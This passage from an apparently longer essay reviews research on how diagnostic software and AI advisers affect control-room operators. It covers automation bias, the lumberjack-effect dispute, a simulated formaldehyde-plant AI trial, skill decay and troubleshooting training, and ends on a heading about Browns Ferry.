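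## What happens to operators' judgment when a system diagnoses for them

The crews at Toledo and in the simulated nuclear emergencies had to work out the cause themselves. A crew with diagnostic software starts with a diagnosis on the screen. A correct diagnosis saves time. But a diagnosis also affects which readings the operators look at and how they interpret them, and this can do harm when the diagnosis is wrong.

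Suppose the reactor pressure in the Tennessee Eastman plant is rising because of a surplus of one reactant, but the software wrongly reports poor condenser cooling as the cause. Without the software, an operator would probably compare the readings that distinguish the possible causes. An operator who trusts the software may increase the cooling without checking those readings. If the pressure keeps rising, that operator knows less about the state of the plant than one who had been looking for the cause from the start.

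Even operators who check the readings may not catch a wrong diagnosis, because people tend to anchor on the first answer they receive and interpret later evidence to fit it. If the system has diagnosed a cooling fault, a slightly warm separator seems to confirm it, and an odd purge gas analysis looks like the result of a slow analyser.

Researchers use "complacency" for the habit of checking an automatic system too little, and "automation bias" for the tendency to let its advice sway a decision. An operator who follows wrong advice makes a commission error, and one who fails to act because the system gave no warning makes an omission error.

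### Technicians and an early expert system

In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), David Woods of Westinghouse described how many designers expected people to work with a diagnostic computer. The computer prompts the person for data and then gives a solution, which the person accepts or rejects. This leaves the person two jobs, gathering data for the machine and catching its mistakes. Woods doubted that people would do the second job well. They are responsible for the outcome, but someone who overrides the computer and is wrong may face serious consequences, so some will accept whatever it recommends.

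A good aid is also hard to overrule because most of an operator's doubts about it can turn out to be wrong. Suppose the software is right in 95 upsets out of 100. An operator's own checks raise doubts about four of the five wrong diagnoses, but also about ten of the 95 correct ones. Of the 14 diagnoses the operator doubts, ten are correct. An operator who learns from experience will therefore start to ignore such doubts, even though they catch most of the software's mistakes.

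*Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine* (Roth, Bennett and Woods, 1987) reports observations of technicians using an expert system, a program built from specialists' rules, to find faults in electromechanical equipment. The program told the technician what to test and chose the next step from the result. Cases often departed from the path its designers had expected because an instruction was too vague, the technician made a mistake that the program could not detect, or the equipment was in a condition that its rules did not cover.

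Technicians who only carried out instructions and entered results had trouble recovering when the program went wrong. Those who did well had their own idea of what the fault might be, so they could tell when the program's questions stopped making sense and could redirect it or work around it. The difference may be partly due to experience, since a technician who knows the equipment well is more likely both to take an active part and to find the fault. Either way, the program didn't remove the need for that knowledge. A modern language model would handle vague answers and unexpected observations better than a fixed set of rules, but someone would still have to notice when it was pursuing the wrong fault.

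### When the aid names the wrong fault

Dietrich Manzey and colleagues in Berlin have studied this situation in a simulated process. Their participants supervise a space capsule's life-support system, which automatically controls oxygen, nitrogen pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. Nine faults can occur, including blocked and leaking valves and a defective sensor. When a fault occurs, an aid sounds an alarm and names the cause. The participant has to send the right repair order and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair takes. Participants also have other tasks to do at the same time, such as recording the carbon dioxide level every 60 seconds.

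Most readings are hidden until the participant clicks on one, which reveals it for ten seconds. The researchers can therefore see which readings someone checked before accepting a diagnosis. Two to four readings are enough to confirm or refute most diagnoses, so a full check takes well under a minute.

In experiments with automated diagnostic aids, many participants did not judge for themselves whether the aid was right. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that in two earlier studies, 21 per cent and 75 per cent of participants followed the aid when its diagnosis was wrong. Most of those who followed it had not looked at all the readings they needed. People who had never seen the aid fail were especially likely to skip the checks.

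The 75 per cent figure comes from Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. The study had 24 participants, so the true rate could be anywhere from about half to nine in ten. During training, the aid missed a fault for some participants, while the rest were only told that it might fail. Those who had experienced a miss later checked more carefully for faults that had raised no alarm. But they trusted the aid's diagnoses as much as the others did, and followed the wrong one just as often. People apparently learn to distrust only the function that failed, so a crew that has seen many false alarms may still believe a false diagnosis.

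People can accept a wrong diagnosis even after checking the right readings. In a second experiment in their 2012 paper, Manzey and colleagues found signs that some participants saw readings that contradicted the aid but discounted them, while others opened the right readings without taking in what they showed. Bainbridge had earlier noted that operators can log readings by hand without noticing the numbers. Requiring operators to open certain screens before accepting a diagnosis would therefore prevent only some of these errors.

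A wrong diagnosis is also worse than none. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015), Wickens, Clegg and colleagues gave participants an aid that worked perfectly for several trials and then either disappeared or gave a wrong answer. Participants who lost the aid took longer and were somewhat less accurate, while those who received a wrong answer lost much more accuracy. This supports using classifiers that can answer "unknown", although a crew that suddenly gets no diagnosis may not immediately do as well as one that never had an aid.

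Most participants in such experiments are students with a few hours' training, who might be less careful than licensed operators. But Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that experts become complacent too and that simple practice does not prevent it. The review found complacency when several tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do in an alarm flood.

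### Does more automation make a failure worse?

An aid that only names a fault leaves the operator to choose a response. When the aid also recommends the response or carries it out, the operator has less reason to think about the plant. If the problem is that operators become less involved, more automation should do more harm when the system fails.

An experiment with airline pilots supports this prediction. As Manzey and colleagues describe it, Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots a simulated flight in which ice formed on either the wings or the tailplane. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Pilots with a correct aid responded properly much more often than pilots with none. When the aid was wrong, pilots who had it did worse than pilots with none, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the aid. Wrong information did more harm when it came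 with a recommended action.

In the Berlin experiments, Manzey and colleagues assigned 56 engineering students to manual control or one of three aids. The simplest aid gave a diagnosis, the next added a list of actions, and the third carried out the actions once the participant approved. The aids improved performance by an amount that depended on the degree of automation. As expected, participants who had used the third aid had trouble returning to manual control. But the degree of automation did not affect how likely participants were to follow a wrong diagnosis. Leaving the choice of action to the operator may therefore give little protection against a wrong diagnosis, because the diagnosis largely determines that choice.

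An earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues, which used a similar simulation, even found an advantage for more automation. Participants whose system acted on its own unless they vetoed it coped better when it later broke down, apparently because they had used the spare time to check its diagnoses. But time pressure differed between the groups, so the degree of automation may not have been the reason they coped better.

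In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. Each experiment measured routine performance, and either performance when the automation unexpectedly failed or how well people understood the situation beforehand. With more automation, people generally performed better in routine conditions and had less work to do, but they understood the situation less well and performed worse after a failure. The researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder.

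The calculation behind this finding was fairly crude. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions of the automation from least to most automated, ranked the results, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. They ranked two results differently only if the difference was statistically significant, so an experiment with too few participants to detect an effect could score zero. The method shows the direction of an effect better than its size, so a plant manager can't use it to predict the number of extra failures.

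### The dispute over nuclear operators

Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubt that the finding applies to control rooms. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they observed that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone other than students, and that those four showed little sign of the trade-off. For example, air traffic controllers performed about equally well at every degree of automation, whether or not it failed.

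The pilots' experiment was also among the four, but it fits this argument less well. Jamieson and Skraaning's summary of it mentions only that routine performance improved with more automation. It leaves out that wrong advice did more harm when the aid was more automated. So at least one experiment with professionals in a realistic simulator did find something like the lumberjack effect.

Jamieson and Skraaning also reanalysed several nuclear simulator studies and summarised them in slides from 2018. In one study, automation took a whole plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning looked for moments when operators had lost track of the plant. They identified 17 probable cases, had experts examine each, and concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. But the experiment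 did not vary the degree of automation, so it could not show whether operators would have done better with less of it.

Another study used a French simulator to compare versions of a computerised procedure system. More automation made routine work more efficient but had no measurable effect on workload, awareness or performance after a failure. Judging from the statistics, the study had only about six participants, most of whom were engineers rather than licensed operators. They worked alone and didn't have to use the system.

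The main evidence came from Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), who studied licensed operators on the Halden simulator. The operators tested the plant's pressure-relief equipment using a computerised system with either no automation or one of three degrees of it. During the test, a relief valve failed to close. The degree of automation made no significant difference to how well the operators dealt with the valve, and by the researchers' measure, more automation improved their awareness of the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect was of little use to designers of complex systems.

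Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, that the aid itself had never failed. The fault was in a plant valve, and the procedure system kept working correctly. A working aid would not be expected to make a plant fault harder to manage, and might make it easier. A test of the lumberjack effect would have required the procedure system to stop working or recommend a wrong step. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the benefits of automation with its drawbacks.

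Each condition had only eight crews. With eight crews, a simple comparison of two versions would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference were at least about 1.2 times the typical variation between crews. Researchers could easily miss a smaller effect that still mattered to a plant.

The two sides also disagreed about how to measure awareness. The Halden researchers asked operators which measurements were most important at that moment. Wickens and colleagues objected that someone can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The crew at Three Mile Island did not know that a valve was open. Jamieson and Skraaning had already defended the measure in the slides, arguing that it responded to changes in the scenario and had worked well in another experiment.

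The operators' own ratings, however, fitted the lumberjack effect. With more automation, they reported more of the difficulties that researchers associate with being out of touch with the process. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because the performance scores did not decline. That is defensible, since people can feel less involved and still do the job, but the ratings make it harder to say that the study found no support for the effect.

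Jamieson and Skraaning defended their study in a rejoinder the same year, and in 2024 argued that researchers define automation failure too narrowly. Their broader criticism is partly convincing, because when they tried to classify six realistic nuclear scenarios by degree of automation, they could justify almost any ranking, depending on how they counted the controllers, interlocks and automatic sequences. A manager can't easily apply a rule about "more automation" to a plant with hundreds of automatic devices.

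The Halden result is reassuring about decision support when the aid is right, because it suggests that a sound procedure system does not by itself make operators slow to deal with a broken valve. The laboratory studies and the pilots' experiment are better evidence about wrong advice, but no study in the dispute has given licensed control-room crews a wrong diagnosis. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for complex workplaces.

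### An AI adviser at a simulated formaldehyde plant

A more recent experiment tested an AI adviser in a simulated chemical plant. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, divided 92 participants into four equal groups and analysed the results of 87. The first group had paper procedures and an ordinary alarm system. The second had an alarm system that filtered out unimportant alarms, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had all of this and the AI adviser.

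The AI combined a probabilistic model with reinforcement learning. The model, built mainly from the plant's physical equations, inferred faults from conflicting readings, such as a nitrogen control set to automatic while little nitrogen was flowing. It then forecast the next ten minutes under different actions and chose the one with the lowest expected cost. Reinforcement learning turned the model's recommended range into an exact setting. In one case, it chose a nitrogen flow of 5.6 cubic metres an hour from a range of 4 to 7. The system ignored any value outside the model's range. The participant saw the fault, its likely consequences and a short list of steps.

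Each participant faced three scenarios. In the easiest, the automatic control of a tank's pressure failed. In the next, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup was slow to start. In the hardest, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms and threatened to overheat the reactor. The participant could not repair this fault from the control room, so they had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while a field operator worked on the repair.

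Participants with the AI reacted and recovered much faster in the two easier scenarios than those with only on-screen procedures, but they were not significantly more likely to avoid failure. Nearly everyone succeeded in the easiest scenario anyway, so the AI mainly saved time there. In the second scenario, it also made the consequences for the tank less serious.

In the hardest scenario, the AI brought no clear improvement. Amazu and colleagues estimated each group's chance of success with two statistical models, which disagree about which group did best:

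| Support | Success in the hardest scenario, Bayesian network | Success in the hardest scenario, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Paper procedures, ordinary alarms | 22% | 31% |
| Paper procedures, filtered alarms | 52% | 38% |
| On-screen procedures, filtered alarms | 36% | 43% |
| On-screen procedures, filtered alarms and AI | 31% | 45% |

The only finding common to all the models is that the group with the least support did worst. In direct comparisons between successive groups, filtering the alarms was the only change that significantly reduced failures (p = 0.034). That result is uncertain because it was one of 31 tests on that pair of groups, and one or two would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance. Still, it makes sense that filtering would help most during an alarm flood, and it is a much simpler change than adding an AI.

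*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) examined how well participants in the same experiment understood the plant, comparing 25 who had the AI with 23 who did not. During each scenario, participants answered questions about the plant's present state and what would happen next. The AI group scored significantly lower overall, particularly on questions about monitoring and intervention. However, when participants rated their own awareness after each scenario, the groups did not differ significantly. People with the AI may therefore have understood less without realising it. They were also less frustrated, which could make a gap in understanding harder to notice.

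*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) is less consistent about data from 47 of the participants. The abstract reports that the system increased awareness, but the introduction says it may reduce awareness and encourage over-reliance. The different measures of awareness may explain the contradiction, so the finding of reduced awareness depends largely on one method of measuring it.

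Lower awareness did not produce worse results in this experiment, probably because the AI gave good guidance. The researchers never deliberately made it give wrong advice. In the second scenario, it first wrongly identified a control valve as the cause, then corrected the diagnosis after ten seconds. In the third, its first recommendation did not solve the problem, and it then recommended calling a supervisor. Neither case tested whether people would keep following advice that was confident but wrong, which is when a poor understanding of the plant would do the most harm.

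Most participants were chemical engineering students. Experienced operators might gain less from the AI in the easy scenarios, because they already know what to do. They might also notice sooner when its advice didn't fit the plant. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest using the AI when there is too little time for the ordinary procedures, and otherwise having operators work through the procedures themselves. But when time is short, operators are also least able to check whether the AI is right.

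### When rare failures outweigh frequent successes

A diagnostic aid can reduce the number of unresolved upsets and still make a plant more dangerous. Suppose, using invented figures, that diagnostic software is right about 95 of a plant's 100 upsets. In these ordinary upsets, correct advice reduces the crew's failure rate from 10 to 1 per cent. In the other five, the hard upsets, wrong advice raises it from 20 to 60 per cent.

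| | Ordinary upsets unresolved (of 95) | Hard upsets unresolved (of 5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the aid | 0.95 | 3 | 3.95 |
| Without the aid | 9.5 | 1 | 10.5 |

The aid prevents more than six failures in every 100 upsets, but it triples the number of hard upsets that the crew fails to resolve. If a hard failure costs c times as much as an ordinary one, the two arrangements cost the same when

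0.95 + 3c = 9.5 + c

which gives c = 4.275. The aid is therefore worse overall if a hard failure costs more than about 4.3 ordinary ones. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated acetone plant, where an upset left alone cost about $20,000 on average, a hard failure would have to cost about $86,000. A serious fire would cost far more.

If a trip reliably shuts down the plant whenever the crew fails to control an upset, failing on a hard upset costs about as much as failing on an ordinary one, so the diagnostic software is clearly worth having. The danger is in upsets that can get past the trips, as the naphtha overflow at Toledo did. A company could therefore reasonably use the software on one unit and not on another, depending on how well the trips protect each.

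Making the software more accurate would raise the break-even point more than better checking by the crew. If the software were right in 99 upsets out of 100, with the same failure rates, the break-even point would rise from 4.3 to about 22. If better checking cut failures under wrong advice from 60 to 40 per cent, the break-even point would rise to about 8.6.

Software that flagged upsets it could not diagnose could do nearly as well as more accurate software. If it reported "unknown" in four of the five hard upsets, and the crew then did as well as it would have unaided, the break-even point would be about 21. If the crew was unprepared for the missing diagnosis and failed in 30 per cent of those cases instead of 20, the break-even point would drop to about 11.

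The example may be unfair to the aid in one respect, because an upset that misleads software may also mislead people. In the simulated emergencies that Roth, Mumaw and Lewis studied, crews failed to reach the full explanation in 39 per cent of cases. If an unaided crew failed that often in the hard upsets, the aid would be the better choice unless a hard failure did more than about eight times as much harm as an ordinary one. A company would need to measure both failure rates on the same upsets, because testing the software alone does not show what the crew would have done without it.

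The failure rates may also change as operators get used to the software. Wang and Baiocchi's *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that advise people, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. They recommend comparing experienced users of an algorithm with first-time users, and taking it away from some experienced users to see whether they have become worse at deciding alone.

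Plant operators could go a long time without seeing the software make a mistake. If a crew had one upset a month and the software diagnosed 95 per cent of them correctly, wrong diagnoses would be 20 months apart on average. Manzey and colleagues found that an aid's failures affect people's reliance on it more than its successes do, so the crew might check diagnoses carefully for a while after each mistake, but many members would probably have stopped by the next one.

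## Whether troubleshooting skill fades, and what training preserves

Operators who seldom have to find a fault unaided may get worse at it over months and years. But an operator who performs poorly in an upset may instead never have learned the skill, or may have it but lack an up-to-date picture of the plant. These problems need different remedies. Half an hour of practice may bring back a forgotten start-up sequence, but not one the operator never learned. At Toledo, the night shift needed a better handover, because practice would not have told them that the day shift had closed the outlet of the gas plant's tower.

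### Two weeks without practice

Barbara Frank and Annette Kluge, psychologists at Ruhr University Bochum, have measured how people forget a procedure, using a simulated plant that separates waste water into clean water and gas. Engineering students learn to start it up in 13 steps, such as setting a valve to a given flow and waiting for a tank to pass 200 litres. Start-ups suit this research because operators at real plants rarely do them.

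Frank and Kluge, in *The effects of general mental ability and memory on adaptive transfer*, analysed 33 students who had learned the task in a two-hour session. On their best attempt without the manual, the students produced an average of 383 litres of purified gas. On their first attempt two weeks later, they averaged 56 litres, 85 per cent less. This somewhat exaggerates the loss, because it compares the best of four attempts with a single one, but the students had clearly forgotten much of the procedure.

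A short refresher can prevent part of this loss. *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018) reports three experiments with 80 students each. One used the basic start-up, one added steps that depended on a temperature reading, and one required two sequences at once. A week after training, a quarter of the students practised four start-ups with the manual, and another quarter did one start-up from memory as a test. A third group did exercises such as ordering the steps and finding mistakes in a written sequence, and the rest did nothing. In the third week, all the students started up the plant again without help.

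| Refresher in week 2 | Basic start-up | Steps depending on a reading | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with the manual | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| One test from memory | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Written exercises | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

The percentages are the mistakes that students made in week 3 as a share of the mistakes they could have made. The groups averaged between 11 and 27 per cent at the end of training, so even practice did not fully preserve the skill. The test did not work better than further practice, although research on classroom learning had suggested that it would. That may be because the practice group did four start-ups and the test group only one. The advantage of practice was statistically significant in only some comparisons.

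These results probably overstate how much a licensed operator would forget, because the students had only two hours of training and people retain a skill longer the better they have learned it. The students also had no manual in the final test, whereas a real crew would have the written procedure open. The experiments are good evidence that people should not rely on memory for a long sequence of steps. They are weaker evidence about troubleshooting, because the students did not have to work out what was wrong.

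### Eight months without practice

Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000), in *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, came closer to testing troubleshooting. They used a spacecraft life-support simulation like the one in Manzey's experiments, but without a diagnostic aid. Twenty-five people, most of them students, trained for about six hours. Some learned to follow set procedures for finding and managing faults. The others learned how the parts of the system affect one another, and had to predict what each fault would do. Everyone kept a written fault-finding guide. Eight months later, 17 of them returned for a second test.

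The researchers expected a general decline but did not find one. The share of time that important readings spent outside their safe range fell from 5.2 to 3.0 per cent. Wrong first diagnoses rose from 13 to 18 per cent, but the group was so small that the rise could easily be chance. The clearest loss was in speed. The time taken to identify a fault rose from 92 to 131 seconds among people trained on procedures, and from 109 to 113 seconds among those trained on the system.

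Extra practice and repeated faults explain part of the apparent improvement. Sauer and colleagues used only the first hour of the three-hour first test session for the comparison, so participants had two more hours of practice before their eight-month break. The second test also followed the same plan as the first, so faults that were new in the first test were more familiar in the second. Control during practised faults got worse, though it remained good. The study suggests that people with a guide can still find faults after a long break, but it does not rule out some forgetting.

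### Which skills last

*Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (2022), a review of 58 studies, found that people forget long sequences of separate steps faster than they lose skills that involve continuous adjustment, and that they retain facts fairly well. This evidence does not support Bainbridge's expectation that the fine judgment involved in moving a valve would be especially likely to fade. But the review's average interval without practice was only about 17 weeks and the longest was three years, and an operator may go more than three years without a serious upset.

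Airline pilots provide the closest evidence about professionals. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even though many said they seldom practised these skills. They had more trouble with cognitive tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step, and recognising failed instruments. Pilots who stayed mentally involved while the automation was flying seemed to retain the cognitive skills better.

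The study did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. Pilots usually handle the controls during take-off and landing, while a console operator may go for weeks without controlling a loop by hand, so the findings may overstate how well operators keep their manual skill. The findings on thinking tasks apply better to plants, because an operator also has to know where the plant is heading and notice when an instrument is wrong.

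A crew can also lose skill as a team. According to the 2022 review, teams get worse at coordinating and sharing what they know, and individual forgetting does not fully explain the decline. This loss could be serious, because in the simulated emergencies that Roth and colleagues studied, a colleague's better explanation sometimes rescued the crew. The review found no studies of refresher training for teams on complex tasks.

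### The isolation condenser at Fukushima Daiichi

At Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1, operators had to judge whether the isolation condenser was working although none of them had used it before that day, according to the December 2011 interim report of the government-appointed committee that investigated the accident. An isolation condenser is safety equipment that cools a reactor after it has shut down. Steam from the reactor flows through tubes in a tank of water, condenses and runs back by gravity. The condenser needs no pumps, but it works only if the valves on its pipes are open.

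The condenser started automatically after the earthquake on 11 March 2011. Operators stopped it about ten minutes later because the reactor was cooling faster than their procedures allowed, then ran part of it on and off to control the pressure. When the tsunami flooded the plant's electrical equipment, the control room lost its power and its readings. The circuit that detects broken pipes also lost power, which caused it to send a signal to close the condenser's valves, as it would have done after a real break. The operators could not see the valves' positions and did not realise at first what the circuit had done.

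A working condenser boils the water in its tank and sends large amounts of steam out of the building, but staff saw a little steam and took it as a sign that the condenser was running. At 18:18, some indicator lights came back and showed two valves closed. The operators opened them, saw steam appear and then stop, and closed one again because they feared the tank had run dry. Staff in the site's emergency centre still believed the condenser was cooling the reactor. Core damage was probably already under way that evening.

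Reopening the valves earlier might not have saved the core, because other valves inside the containment building had also lost power and may have been partly closed. But the committee concluded that neither the operators nor the emergency staff understood the condenser well enough. Nobody had any experience with it that a refresher could have restored. Running the condenser during a planned test would have let operators see and hear its normal operation, and a simulator exercise could have taught them what its valves do when power fails. The operators also lacked current information about the plant's condition, which training alone could not have supplied once the instruments failed.

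### Early evidence from AI assistance

Doctors who use AI every day provide the most direct evidence so far that professionals may lose skill through using it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres in Poland that had introduced software to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the software, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

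The comparison was not randomised, so something other than the software may explain the drop. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those with AI, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients in the second period may also have had fewer adenomas to find, since the detection rate even with the software was 25.3 per cent, lower than before its introduction. However, the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences between patients.

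The finding gives reason to worry that control room operators could lose skill too, but it is a poor guide to how much. A doctor looks for growths many times a day, so the software can change habits quickly. Plant operators diagnose upsets much less often and reason from many readings over minutes or hours, so they may lose skill more slowly or have less of it to begin with.

Randomised studies have dealt mainly with people who are still learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Compared with students who had no chatbot, those with an ordinary one did 48 per cent better in practice but 17 per cent worse in a later examination taken without it. A version that gave teacher-designed hints improved practice performance by 127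 per cent and largely avoided the drop in examination results.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar problem among 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz about the library, compared with 67 per cent for those without one, and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who had it do the work.

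These people had learned less of a skill rather than lost it, which is probably the greater risk for a trainee who joins a plant that already has diagnostic software. Mathematics exercises differ greatly from refinery work, and both experiments tested learning over hours or weeks, not years. Programming is closer, because finding an error in code also means testing possible causes. A company could reasonably have trainees state a diagnosis before they see the software's, then ask the software to explain any difference.

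### Practising for faults that nobody can simulate

For faults that no simulator can include, Bainbridge recommended teaching operators general strategies by having them "practise solving problems within the known information". Learning to recognise a set of faults would not be enough, because it does not prepare them for an unknown fault or for deciding what to do about it.

A trainer could follow this advice with the problem from Toledo. The level reading on a drum starts rising, and the crew has to find out why. The trainer changes the source of the liquid each time, and sometimes no liquid is flowing in and the gauge is wrong. Because operators can't memorise the answer, they have to practise the search. They list every pipe that could feed the drum, use readings or field checks to rule pipes out, and decide how long they can safely go on looking. The next real fault may be in a different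 vessel, but much the same search would work there.

Several experiments have measured whether this general kind of training helps with new faults. In *The effects of heuristic rule training on operator performance*, Sauer, Burkolter and colleagues tested 39 trainee operators from Swiss chemical companies on the life-support simulation. All had about four hours of training based on procedures. For 25 minutes of it, one group learned six rules of thumb, including a warning not to confuse one fault with another and advice to act even when a situation is unfamiliar. The other group spent that time hearing about how astronauts are selected. A week later, both groups faced faults they had practised, new faults of a similar type, and complex faults in which the obvious control was unavailable.

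| Result a week after training | With rules of thumb | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Practised faults misdiagnosed | 30% | 48% |
| New faults misdiagnosed | 44% | 58% |
| Control failures during new faults | 9.5% | 8.0% |
| Control failures during complex faults | 21.6% | 16.3% |

The rules improved diagnosis, but about as much for practised faults as for new ones. They also made control worse during new and complex faults, and left the trainees more tired. Sauer and colleagues suggest that rules telling people to think carefully may have conflicted with rules telling them to act. A better diagnosis would be of little use in a real upset if the plant tripped before the operator reached it. The test may also have been easier than real use, because the rules were on a card beside each screen, on posters and on a projected slide.

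In *Adaptability of Training in Simulated Process Control*, Hockey, Sauer and Wastell (2007) gave two groups six hours of training on the same kind of simulation. One group learned procedures, and the other learned how the system works (system training). The group with system training controlled the simulated process better, especially during unfamiliar and complex faults. The group trained in procedures did better on less important tasks and was less affected by noise. Hockey and colleagues therefore recommend teaching both, which seems sensible for a control room full of alarms. In the eight-month study, however, system training had no significant advantage in control during new faults.

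Burkolter, Kluge and colleagues also studied training in managing attention in *Comparative study of three training methods for enhancing process control performance*, testing 40 students immediately after five hours of training, then two and six weeks later. Repeated drill worked best for diagnosing familiar faults. The most helpful training for new faults combined shifting trainees' priorities between tasks with occasional pauses in the simulation, when trainees were asked what was happening and what would happen next. Shifting priorities without these questions helped less than the researchers had expected.

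The type of training that works best may also depend on the trainee. Kluge, Ritzmann and colleagues compared drill with training in which people learn from errors, and tested 38 trainees nine weeks later on familiar and unfamiliar faults. Those with high general ability benefited more from drill. In the waste-water experiment, Frank and Kluge also gave students a problem they had not trained for, in which one inflow was closed and deliveries were smaller than usual. Students with higher general ability produced more gas (correlation 0.39), but the correlation with memory was not significant (0.14). With only 33 students, the plausible ranges are about 0.05 to 0.64 for ability and −0.21 to 0.46 for memory, so these results don't establish that ability matters more than memory.

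According to the 2022 review, beginners gain most from first making the basic actions routine and then learning how the system fits together. Drill preserves the practised skill but does not necessarily help in a new situation. In one study, watching videos of good and bad performance did not slow forgetting but helped people deal with something new. In another, the teams that performed best after a period without practice were those whose trainers had deliberately disrupted their usual ways of coordinating. This gives some support for varied and misleading simulator scenarios, but it is only one study of teams.

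### Teaching operators to reason in a severe accident

In *Cognitive Skill Training for Nuclear Power Plant Operational Decision Making*, Mumaw, Swatzler and colleagues (1994) worked out in more detail what such training should cover. They studied severe accidents, in which the core overheats beyond what the plant's designers allowed for and written guidance may be less exact. They divided decision-making into monitoring the plant, interpreting its state, predicting what will happen next, planning, carrying out the plan and learning from the result. They then used 12 accident scenarios to find out where people would have difficulty, and reviewed 19 training techniques.

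They concluded that good training starts from a description of how an expert handles the task. Trainees work actively on problems and judge their own performance against the expert's. The trainer gives enough help at first to keep the work manageable, and trainees eventually do the whole task. In an exercise based on the isolation condenser, for example, a trainer could stop the simulation after the power fails and ask what evidence the crew has that the condenser is working. An expert's answer would include what the crew should see if the condenser were not working. The trainer could then restart the simulation with less help.

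Mumaw and colleagues did not design a complete programme or measure its effect on operators. Their recommendations fit the experiments fairly well, particularly the finding that stopping a simulation to ask questions helps. But the experiments used a small simulated system, mostly with students, and even with the successful methods, participants failed to diagnose many new faults. The experiments do not show how often a trained crew would solve a serious unforeseen upset in a full-size plant.

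### What to practise, and what it costs

Companies can't refresh every skill often. If a refinery has 30 console operators and each spends half an hour a month on each of 20 rarely used procedures, the practice takes 3,600 hours a year, or about two full-time jobs, before counting instructors and simulators. The evidence suggests that companies could save time by reserving frequent drills for actions too urgent to look up, since operators can read most long sequences from a written procedure. Bainbridge thought that such well-practised actions could "buy time" in a failure that takes longer than a few seconds to develop. Much of the remaining practice could go to diagnosis and planning.

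Controlling the plant by hand during part of each shift is more worthwhile if operators use the time to predict how the plant will respond, because this exercises their knowledge and keeps them aware of the plant's current state. Preserving their skill with valves is a weaker reason, since that skill seems to last fairly well. Where software makes the diagnoses, operators could get much the same benefit from periods without its advice. A company could start with past upsets on a simulator, where a wrong diagnosis can't harm the plant.

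Refresher training is well established in aviation and shipping, but *What should I do now?* reports that the chemical industry has no comparable standard. It describes two field trials of short refreshers. In one, 24 trainee chemical technicians practised emergency tasks in virtual reality, and in the other, 45 people practised teamwork by playing a game at work. Both gave promising results, so a plant may not need a full-scale simulator for every session. But neither trial tested whether people could diagnose a new fault years later.

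### The missing long-term data

No published study appears to have measured how well plant operators diagnose faults unaided after years of working with AI support. The four-year record at Yokkaichi covers only the AI's performance. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, compared degrees of automation on a simulated nuclear plant for the US regulator. More automation sped up some responses but did not consistently reduce workload. The study measured workload, trust and performance during the sessions, so it can't show how skill changes over several years.

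A company about to install diagnostic software could begin to fill this gap by first testing its crews on simulated faults. It would then test them every year on different faults, with the software turned off, and compare them with crews at similar plants that don't use it. If crews correctly diagnosed 70 per cent of new faults at the start, researchers would need about 350 diagnoses before installation and 350 after to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall to 60 per cent. That would take at least 35 crews, each diagnosing ten faults a year, so companies would probably have to pool their results. Any plant that installed the software without testing its crews first would have no baseline for later results.

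## How solutions are found when there is no precedent

A crew can train for years and still face an upset unlike any of its exercises. One argument for keeping people in charge is that only they can solve such a problem, because software learns from past data and there are none for an upset that has never happened before. Two nuclear plants that lost most of their cooling but kept their reactor cores under water show what inventing a solution involves.

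### Browns Ferry, 22 March 1975

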